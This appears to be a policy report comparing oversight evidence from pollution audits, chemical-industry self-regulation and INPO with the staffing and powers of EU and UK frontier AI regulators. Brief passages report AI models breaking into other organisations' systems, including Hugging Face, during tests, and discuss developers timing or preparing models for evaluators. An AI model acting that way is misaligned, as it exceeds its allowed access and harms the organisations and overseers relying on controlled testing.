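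The share of readings within the limits barely rose because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked losing their electricity once the board had accurate reports. A plant slightly over the limit faced little risk from accurate reports, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it cannot show which one mattered most. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at once, so this comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would have been weak on its own. Without rechecks, auditors could take higher fees without reporting more accurately, and rechecks would do less if plants could still hire auditors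 known for leniency.

The reform cost an estimated $1,300 or so a plant and brought estimated benefits of $7,300, though the benefit figure rests on strong assumptions. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the board later revised its own scheme, in January 2015, to provide for random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts.

### When the timetable is public

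The engineers in Gujarat arrived unannounced, but many American air quality monitors run on dates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a year ahead. These monitors check whether outdoor air meets the EPA's limits on fine particles, and they run only one day in six to save money.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on the one day in six when these monitors ran with the air on the other five. Particle pollution around the monitors was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% in counties whose recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and it almost disappeared when the air in those same counties had been clean.

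A six-day cycle falls on a different weekday each time, so ordinary weekly routines cannot produce this pattern. Zou also found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a one-in-six-day monitor closed. These results are hard to explain except by deliberate avoidance.

Local governments may have been responsible along with factories. The EPA judges whole counties, and a county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Zou found that local governments in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking residents to help reduce pollution. These warnings clean the air for a day, but they also make the official record show cleaner air than people usually breathe.

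Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity but cost more. According to EPA figures from 1993, running a monitoring site every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. An unpredictable schedule might achieve much of the benefit with fewer readings, although the EPA had chosen a fixed cycle partly because random dates would be costly to administer.

Even a good timetable depends on who operates the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American pollution monitors tended to stop recording when local governments forecast bad air. They found clusters of monitors with that pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. This statistical evidence does not prove that any particular official switched off a monitor, but local governments had both the forecast and a reason to avoid a bad reading.

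### A handful of developers instead of 20,000 plants

The overseers in these studies were all already enforcing binding law. Cal/OSHA could issue fines, Gujarat's board could shut plants down, and the paper mills and American counties faced legal limits with penalties attached. The studies therefore measure what happens when governments add enforcement capacity to binding law, and cannot show what that capacity would achieve without it.

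These studies also provide very little evidence about expertise, because none of them varied it. In Gujarat, engineers already knew how to measure particles in a chimney, and the legal limit was a number. Overseers of frontier AI often have neither an agreed measurement nor a numerical limit. More frequent visits will not help a regulator find a dangerous capability it cannot recognise, so expertise may be the first shortage to fix in AI, even though it was not the obstacle in Gujarat.

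There are so few leading AI companies that a regulator could examine every one, rather than guess which of 20,000 plants to visit. It would still have to choose which models, dangers and safety claims to examine closely, and choosing well requires information. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a programme in which the US federal workplace safety agency selects workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Frontier AI has no comparable record of past harm for identifying the worst risks, and hopefully will never have one for catastrophic risks.

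The small number of leading AI developers also rules out the best kind of evidence, a randomized trial. Levine and colleagues had 409 pairs of workplaces. With only about five companies, even a perfectly run lottery could not separate the effect of an inspection from differences between the companies.

Zou's findings about timing apply fairly well to frontier AI. In pre-release testing, a developer decides when to hand over a model and knows which version the testers will see. It could prepare that version with special care, or use a riskier one inside the company before testing begins. An overseer could partly counter special preparation by retesting released models without warning, through the same access that customers have. Addressing riskier internal use would require the developer's cooperation or a legal right to look inside the company.

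The lesson about independence also applies to AI, because a company that hires its own checker creates the same conflict of interest however few companies there are. The remedy would need adjusting, since random assignment is difficult when only a few organisations can do the work and evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor must first get to know a complicated client. The remedy also raises a question of legal form. Gujarat's board could rewrite its own audit scheme, but California's legislators took the third-party evaluator out of SB 53, so the state would need a new law before it could assign one. A later section examines private reviewers of AI developers, who work under different arrangements.

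A first serious fine would probably get the attention of every leading developer, because there are so few of them and they watch one another closely. It is less certain that it would change their conduct as much as fines changed the paper mills'. Shimshack and Ward thought that most violations at the mills reflected choices about matters such as production and maintenance, and modest fines were apparently enough to alter those choices, whereas an AI developer might have to delay a valuable product to comply. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply*, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found that in the 1980s, paper mills belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions. If large AI companies behave similarly, inspections without consequences would be a poor way to influence them, but this is a large extrapolation from paper mills.

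After Gujarat's audit reform, accurate reports led to cleaner production mainly where a severe penalty was likely. This seems to support the same conclusion, but it may not carry over to frontier AI, because a test of a frontier model can inform the developer as well as the regulator. Plant managers could already measure their own pollution whenever they liked, so an honest audit mainly informed the regulator.

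## When has voluntary oversight worked in other industries?

The American chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme ran for years without outside checks, then introduced them in 2005. Comparing the two periods can help show what checks achieve without a binding law behind them.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, began in Canada in 1985, the year after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one damaged the reputation of all of them.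 The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, but no law required companies to join.

Members promised to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have programmes and specialist staff, but set no limits on pollution. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could have complied by saving paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it. The association could expel members who ignored the codes but never did, partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

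### Responsible Care without outside checks

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that about 3,600 plants had to report to the EPA. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Companies whose plants polluted more than estimated were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

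This selection effect can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose members' plants cut their emissions from 120 tonnes to 90, while other plants go from 80 to 60. Members' plants are still 50% dirtier at the end, which makes the scheme look harmful, even though both groups cut emissions by a quarter. Comparing the cuts instead of the totals is better, but it can still make a scheme that does nothing look effective if the scheme attracts very dirty plants. Such plants tend to improve the following year whatever they join, because an accidental release may have inflated the earlier figure and because they still have cheap fixes available.

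King and Lenox accounted for each company's starting point and still found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they also adjusted for every fixed difference between companies, but that stricter test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half, and non-members' improvement sped up after 1990 while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined.

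Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but didn't affect pollution at a particular plant, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample fell by 4% a year. The method fails if head offices run all their plants alike, because the other plants' characteristics would then be related to pollution at the plant being studied. But two studies with different methods found no benefit.

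A programme with no outside checks could make pollution worse if membership shields companies from pressure. King and Lenox describe membership as a smoke screen that makes careful and careless companies look alike. A company that fears campaigners or lawsuits could join and then spend less on cleaning up once the pressure eases.

The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a drop of 69%, over the same unchecked period. Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15% from the same starting rate. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods point to a benefit.

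Companies had more reason of their own to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. An accident at one chemical company also hurts its competitors. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. The programme may have protected its members' shared reputation fairly well while doing little about pollution.

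### What certification changed

King and Lenox hoped that outside verification would finally allow Responsible Care to fulfil its promise. In 2002 the association announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent, accredited auditing firm. Audits began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round. The programme remained voluntary, so the change comes closest to testing verification with legal form held constant.

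*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with those at other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies adjusted for companies' decisions to join.

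The emissions study could still have missed a moderate benefit. In a preliminary draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reported one estimate with a margin of error from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 25%. Some versions also suggested larger reductions in 2009 and 2010, when companies were renewing their certificates, but the recession was also disrupting production in those years.

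The weakness was probably that auditors confirmed only that a company had a management system, meaning procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress. They did not certify that emissions were below any particular level, so an honest auditor could approve a company whose pollution had not changed. In Gujarat, by contrast, the reformed audits measured chimney emissions, and the pollution board could cut off electricity to plants with terrible readings. The chemical industry's experience is good evidence against certifying procedures when a bad result has few consequences, but it provides little evidence about audits in which a skilled outsider tests the hazard directly.

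The association had modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems that also uses outside auditors. Yet the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001 that Vidovic and colleagues reviewed both found that certified plants cut emissions more than others. The difference may be due to which companies got certified. Companies chose whether to seek ISO 14001, and some researchers thought that environmental leaders had done so first, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be certified. The ISO studies tried to adjust for such differences, but Responsible Care is a stricter test because its members could not choose certification separately from membership.

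Other voluntary programmes have produced similar disputes. Innes and Sam (2008) note that an early study credited the EPA's 33/50 Program, which encouraged companies to reduce toxic releases, with significant cuts. A later analysis argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time, because emissions had been falling anyway.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear power companies built a much more demanding scheme. In December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, INPO at that time covered 66 sites with 104 reactors, run by 26 companies. It had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, nearly $1 million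 per reactor. It paid industry salaries so that its inspectors would know at least as much as the people they inspected.

INPO fully inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing the report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

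Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5 based on the inspectors' findings. About 40% of sites received a 1, and between 10% and 15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO never published the grades. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of the whole conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

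The grades also affected insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, could view the grades at INPO's office and charged lower premiums for sites with top grades. A company that left INPO had to show NEIL how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and would probably soon have had to discuss losing its cover. Finding another insurer would have been hard, since NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). Although the law did not require membership, it was hardly voluntary in practice, and no company ever left.

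Safety improved greatly over INPO's first three decades. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the commission reports that collective radiation accident rates have fallen sixfold since the 1980s. It is hard to estimate how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every company joined, so the improvement can't be explained by only careful companies joining, but there are also no non-members for comparison. Operators were gaining experience throughout, and the government's nuclear regulator was inspecting the same plants.

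### The regulator behind INPO

That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could order a plant to shut down. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged it highly successful but called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". On this view, INPO's polite meetings worked because the participants knew the NRC could intervene if the meetings failed.

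The case that made INPO's reputation supports Rees. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. These weren't enough, and the NRC then ordered the plant to shut. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

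Private pressure had failed for a long time before the government stepped in. But the NRC had INPO's concerns to act on, and INPO's experts had enough standing in the industry to discredit the company's plan. INPO relied on the regulator's authority, but its inspections also made that authority more useful, because the NRC learned about trouble that a company might have preferred to settle quietly. INPO normally kept its reports confidential, but it notified the NRC of serious problems at specific plants.

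INPO is therefore a poor example of enforcement capacity succeeding without legal form, because the NRC had the legal power to close the plants. Nobody knows how long the chief executives would have kept listening to INPO if the NRC had lost that power.

Having a regulator in the background does not guarantee success either. In 2004 the SEC, which had plenty of legal authority over finance, began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices.

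In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards that the US government often adopted as regulations, while also lobbying for the industry. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The institute also resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system, favouring voluntary practices instead. Britain had required something similar for almost two decades before the US did so in 2010. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in culture and regulation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the voluntary standards, but it makes it hard to attribute the gap to the companies'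 general competence.

### When companies fear a new law

Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid new laws. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists avoiding costly government intervention among the motives for Responsible Care. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe can encourage companies to join voluntary programmes by threatening stricter rules.

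A new law would apply to every company, so each benefits from the others' restraint even if it shows none itself. Suppose a law would cost each company $10 million, and restraint by the whole industry would cut the chance of the law from 60% to 20%. That restraint would save each company $4 million on average. If it costs each company only $500,000, the industry as a whole should clearly choose it, but an individual company will consider only how much its own restraint lowers the risk. The table assumes that each company contributes equally to the lower risk.

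| Companies in the industry | Effect of one company's restraint on the chance of a law | Value to that company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160, as in Responsible Care in 1996 | 0.25 percentage points | $25,000 |
| 26, as in INPO | 1.5 percentage points | $154,000 |
| 5 | 8 percentage points | $800,000 |

With these numbers, a company gains from restraint only in the industry of five. In the larger groups, it would do better to break its promise and rely on the others to keep theirs, unless someone can detect and penalize the breach. Real companies differ in size, and one as large as DuPont may benefit enough from the industry's good reputation to restrain itself even if no other company does.

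The threat of regulation also has to last. Government rules covered 13% of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. Companies began to distance themselves from the programme, which had not kept regulation away.

### What the successful schemes shared

INPO is the only clear success among these cases, though Responsible Care may also have reduced accidents early on. Members of both programs had their own reasons to fear accidents, which could ruin the company responsible and hurt the rest of the industry. But shared fear was not sufficient. Bhopal gave chemical companies the same motive to protect their reputation, and it had no effect on their pollution.

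The other conditions come mostly from comparing INPO with Responsible Care.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care from 2005 | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checked | The company itself | Accredited auditing firms | Expert staff and engineers from other companies |
| What they checked | Adoption of the codes | Management systems | How people ran the plant |
| Likely result of doing badly | Pressure from peers, offers of help | Trouble getting a certificate | Explanation to other chief executives, higher premiums, possible report to the NRC |

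Andrew King, of the King and Lenox study, drew a similar list from his research. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarises his view that effective programmes have outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial evaluation of compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. The certification studies suggest that impartiality is not enough, since accredited auditors did not noticeably help when they examined only procedures. Publishing the results seems to matter less than one might expect, because INPO kept its grades secret and relied on a small audience that could act on them.

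With so few cases, nobody can say which of INPO's features were essential. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), Ellis, who had previously led INPO, emphasised how unusual its circumstances were. Nuclear utilities served separate regions and competed little, used essentially the same technology, and had no secrets to protect from one another, so they could let an engineer from a neighbouring utility spend two weeks inside a plant. Frontier AI developers are even fewer, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would find it much harder to accept inspectors on loan from a rival.

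## Who oversees frontier AI, and with what staff?

INPO employed about 400 people to oversee 26 nuclear companies and paid them industry salaries. Governments have smaller teams for frontier AI and pay them far less than AI companies do. The five most important bodies are the EU's AI Office, UK AISI, CAISI, the California Attorney General's office and a new oversight office in New York. The AI Office and UK AISI are the easiest to compare.

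| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Staff closest to the models | 38 in the AI safety unit, 34 in regulation and compliance (July 2026) | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
| Funding | €46.5 million (reported September 2025) | £100 million to begin with (2023) |
| Base pay for senior technical roles | $52,000 to $109,000 (published 2026) | $126,000 to $175,000 (published 2026) |
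| Computing for tests | No clear plan (2026) | Priority access to national supercomputers (2025) |

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports the AI Office's headcount, which came from a Commission official. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* provides the British headcount and both funding figures, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) provides the pay and computing details. The British headcount is almost a year older than the EU one, so the staffing gap may have changed. The funding figures are not annual budgets for the same year, so they show only that Britain started with more money.

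The table leaves out the three American bodies because each is part of a larger agency, and that agency's total headcount is a poor guide to its work on frontier AI. In March 2026 CAISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. California's Attorney General enforces all state law, and New York's office is inside the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. CAISI tests models, so it needs the same scarce specialists as UK AISI. California's work under SB 53 is mostly reading what developers publish and report, and suing if necessary. That requires lawyers and some technical advice, but not a supercomputer.

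### How many people at the AI Office supervise models?

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different things. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026 that the Commission had given a total of more than 140 in a parliamentary reply, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. By the end of July, the official count was 145 staff, 38 of them in the safety unit. A few people may have left that unit, or the two counts may have treated temporary staff differently.

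*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the team as the unit that evaluates models. It is probably the same safety unit, counted on a different day.

The 38 additional staff announced in July are separate from the 38 already in the safety unit. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed the new posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presented them as an expansion already under way. The European Commission's call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), is probably for the same posts. It estimates about 40 openings during 2027, which the Commission may postpone or cancel. Applications stayed open until 8 September, so nobody hired through the call could have been at work when the office's powers took effect on 2 August. MLex's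 *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a separate plan for 53 more staff. These may overlap with the proposed posts, so the two figures should not be added together.

The total of 145 also includes many people who do no supervisory work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. The AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit do the supervising. The other four cover excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. The office promotes the use of AI in Europe as well as policing it, and roughly half of its staff work outside the two supervisory units.

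That leaves 72 people, which is an upper limit for frontier AI because the regulation and compliance unit also works on parts of the act that have little to do with the most capable models, such as the rules for AI in hiring or education. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. The number who supervise general-purpose models is therefore probably between 35 and 72.

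The EU's AI Office has grown. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, counted about 85 staff in December 2024, around 30 of whom worked on the act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). He complained that the Commission had promised 80 additional staff for the act a year earlier and had then spread its people across the whole office.

### National authorities are late

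EU countries must appoint national authorities to enforce most of the act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to the underlying models. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would serve as the single point of contact was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 countries had done so. 高 (2026) cites this figure from a European Parliament briefing in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that most member states do not yet have the enforcement capacity on which the act's remedies depend. Germany's draft law would give its authority the equivalent of 100 full-time staff, more than the AI Office's two supervisory units have combined.

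These delays have a limited effect on frontier developers because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. But the Commission cannot force entry to a company's premises, and would need help from national authorities if a developer refused to cooperate. These authorities also recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI Office. Amendments to the act in 2026 added to the office's work by giving it sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

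### Why the AI Office struggles to hire

An AI researcher who wants one of the 2027 jobs must be an EU citizen with thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. The candidate registers in the EU's recruitment database and separately expresses interest. When a post opens, officials search for the best matches and may invite them to sit a multiple-choice test, attend an interview, or both. A successful candidate gets a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total.

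Hiring takes months, and good candidates have other offers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some had taken other jobs while they waited. Officials also feel pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, although there seems to be no formal quota. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission announced about 19 months later, at the end of July 2026, that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

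The citizenship rule limits hiring more because Europe has few such specialists. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that many move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Pay makes all of this worse. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Base salary |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
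| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The lowest British salary is higher than the highest one in Brussels. EU staff pay little tax, so the real difference is smaller, but the company figures leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. Nobody expects a government to match company pay. The comparison with Britain is more embarrassing for the Commission because UK AISI is also a public body.

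UK AISI avoided several of these obstacles by design. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. It also pays technical specialists, who were the hardest staff to find, more than the normal civil service rate. Legal and policy staff don't get this higher pay. Legal staff earn $58,000 to $101,000, about the same as their counterparts in Brussels, and policy staff earn less than their Brussels counterparts.

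The AI Office has still attracted some strong researchers, including one from Google and one from UK AISI, but at least two of its staff moved in the other direction in 2025.

Some of this shortage comes from legal form, because EU staff law fixes the Commission's pay scales. A larger budget would let the AI Office hire more people but not match British salaries. A government could therefore fund an agency and still leave it unable to hire the experts it needs.

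### What outsiders can supply

The AI Office can borrow some of the expertise it lacks. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel advises on which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them. It can also send the office a formal alert about a risk, which allows the office to open an evaluation. The office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations, and national authorities may also ask for the panel's help, according to the European Parliament (2026).

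The panel's 60 advisers can supplement the office's employees but not replace them. A good adviser can tell the office that a developer's biological safety test is too easy, and that advice may be more valuable than the work of several junior recruits. Employees still have to obtain the model, run a harder test and write up the results. The panel had also only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

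Contracted evaluators could do that work, and the pay scales would not apply because the Commission would be paying a firm rather than an individual. But the supply of evaluators is limited. METR has about 30 staff and concentrates almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The office would also need its own staff to specify the work and judge whether the firm had done it well. An evaluator that also earned money from developers would have a conflict of interest like that of Gujarat's auditors.

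The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in 2026. ENISA's expertise is valuable for dealing with hacking but does not cover biological weapons or models that escape human control.

The office can also learn from people inside the industry. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on another company's model. A well-placed engineer could reveal a breach that a year of testing would miss. These channels cost little, but they work only if the office has enough staff to follow up on the tips.

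### What headcount leaves out

UK AISI has roughly three times as many staff as the AI Office's supervisory units, but the two bodies do different jobs. The AI Office has to write guidelines, answer complaints and build cases that will survive a challenge in court. Its new posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists. UK AISI enforces no law, so it can devote more of its staff to studying models. Enforcing a binding law therefore takes some of the staff time that a voluntary body can spend on testing.

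Testers also need computing power. UK AISI found that models succeeded at more hacking tasks when it gave each attempt more computing power. A tester with too little could therefore mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear guidance in the AI Act on where the AI Office would get the computing power it needs. Renting it from a commercial cloud provider could be risky because the tests may involve powerful models and sensitive data.

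The staffing figures also don't measure experience. Christoph points out that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, could draw on years of competition cases. The AI Office has had no comparable practice. Short contracts could make experience harder to build, because a specialist may leave just after learning how an investigation works and be replaced by a beginner, with no change in the headcount.

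An agency also has to learn of an incident before it can act. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. More staff might not have helped with that, and would not remove political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price". An agency of 200 people that fears such threats may constrain developers less than a bolder agency of 50.

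### Is a small team enough?

Most published estimates say that the AI Office needs far more people.

| Source of estimate | Recommended staff | AI Office in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voss, 2024 | Over 200 in the two supervisory units by the end of 2025 | 72 |
| Independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice | 100 in the AI safety unit | 38 |
| The same experts | 200 implementing the AI Act | About 72 |
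| Pour Demain, a think tank | At least 160 supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | 72 at most |

If the Commission filled all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody left, the two units would have about 112 people, still well below the Pour Demain figure that Christoph reports.

These numbers are informed judgements by people who wanted strong enforcement. Voss argued partly by analogy with the 200 staff the Commission had promised for the Digital Services Act. Experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) named sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as one of two key factors in keeping Europe's AI rules effective as the technology changes. Their answer supports the general concern about resources but doesn't provide a staffing target.

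The case for a small team rests on the small number of leading developers. Touzet argues that the office should concentrate its 35 enforcers on the handful of companies with the most capable models, though she does not claim that 35 are enough. With five such companies, the office's 72 supervisory staff would amount to about 14 per company, compared with about 15 at INPO. Even 35 people would allow seven per company, a respectable team if they know what to look for. The act also requires developers to do much of the work by testing their own models and documenting the results. A skilled reviewer can often find the weak point in a safety report without repeating every test.

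Voss objects that the AI Office needs expertise in every systemic risk, as well as in law and the market, and has to move as fast as the technology. A virologist cannot do the work of a hacking expert. Gardhouse and colleagues add that if METR needs 30 people for agent risks alone, the office can hardly cover every risk with a few dozen. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because METR invents new tests that a regulator can reuse, although someone has to keep inventing them as models improve.

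The comparison with INPO also fails because a nuclear plant changes little between inspections two years apart, whereas an AI developer may release several models in a year. For a rough estimate of how many testers this pace would require, suppose five developers each release six models a year, and the office tests every model for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Each test takes three people three weeks, and each person works 44 weeks a year. These values are invented, and the estimate includes only the testers.

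| Case | Tests per year | Testers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five developers, six releases each | 120 | 25 |
| Twice as many releases | 240 | 49 |
| Twice as many releases, but the office tests only one in four | 60 | 12 |
| All 24 companies that had signed the Code of Practice, six releases each | 576 | 118 |

A team of the AI Office's present size could manage the first case if most of its technical staff did nothing else. It could manage the third comfortably if it chose the right releases. It would be far too small for the last, although many of those 24 companies build models that need much less scrutiny. The view that a small team is enough is therefore plausible for a regulator that tests selectively and relies on developers' own reports for the rest. It is much less plausible if those reports are unreliable, because the regulator would have to do more testing itself.

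Developers can also double their releases within months, while the AI Office must wait for the 2027 budget to hire anyone to keep up.

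## What has the EU AI Act changed, before and since it became enforceable?

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties in the EU since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The duties stayed the same while the Commission's powers changed, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

The AI Office gained new powers in August 2026 but few new staff, so comparing the periods before and after can show what a right to compel adds to a small team, but not what a larger team would add. In July 2026, just before the powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Developers who have behaved differently since then may have been reacting to those incidents rather than to the law.

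According to a European Commission summary, every provider must write technical documentation for its models, share it with companies that build on them and with regulators who ask, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

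### The Commission's four powers

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information | Yes, from August 2026 |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | None announced |
| 93 | Request that a developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

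The simplest of these powers is the request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission's AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants and a deadline.

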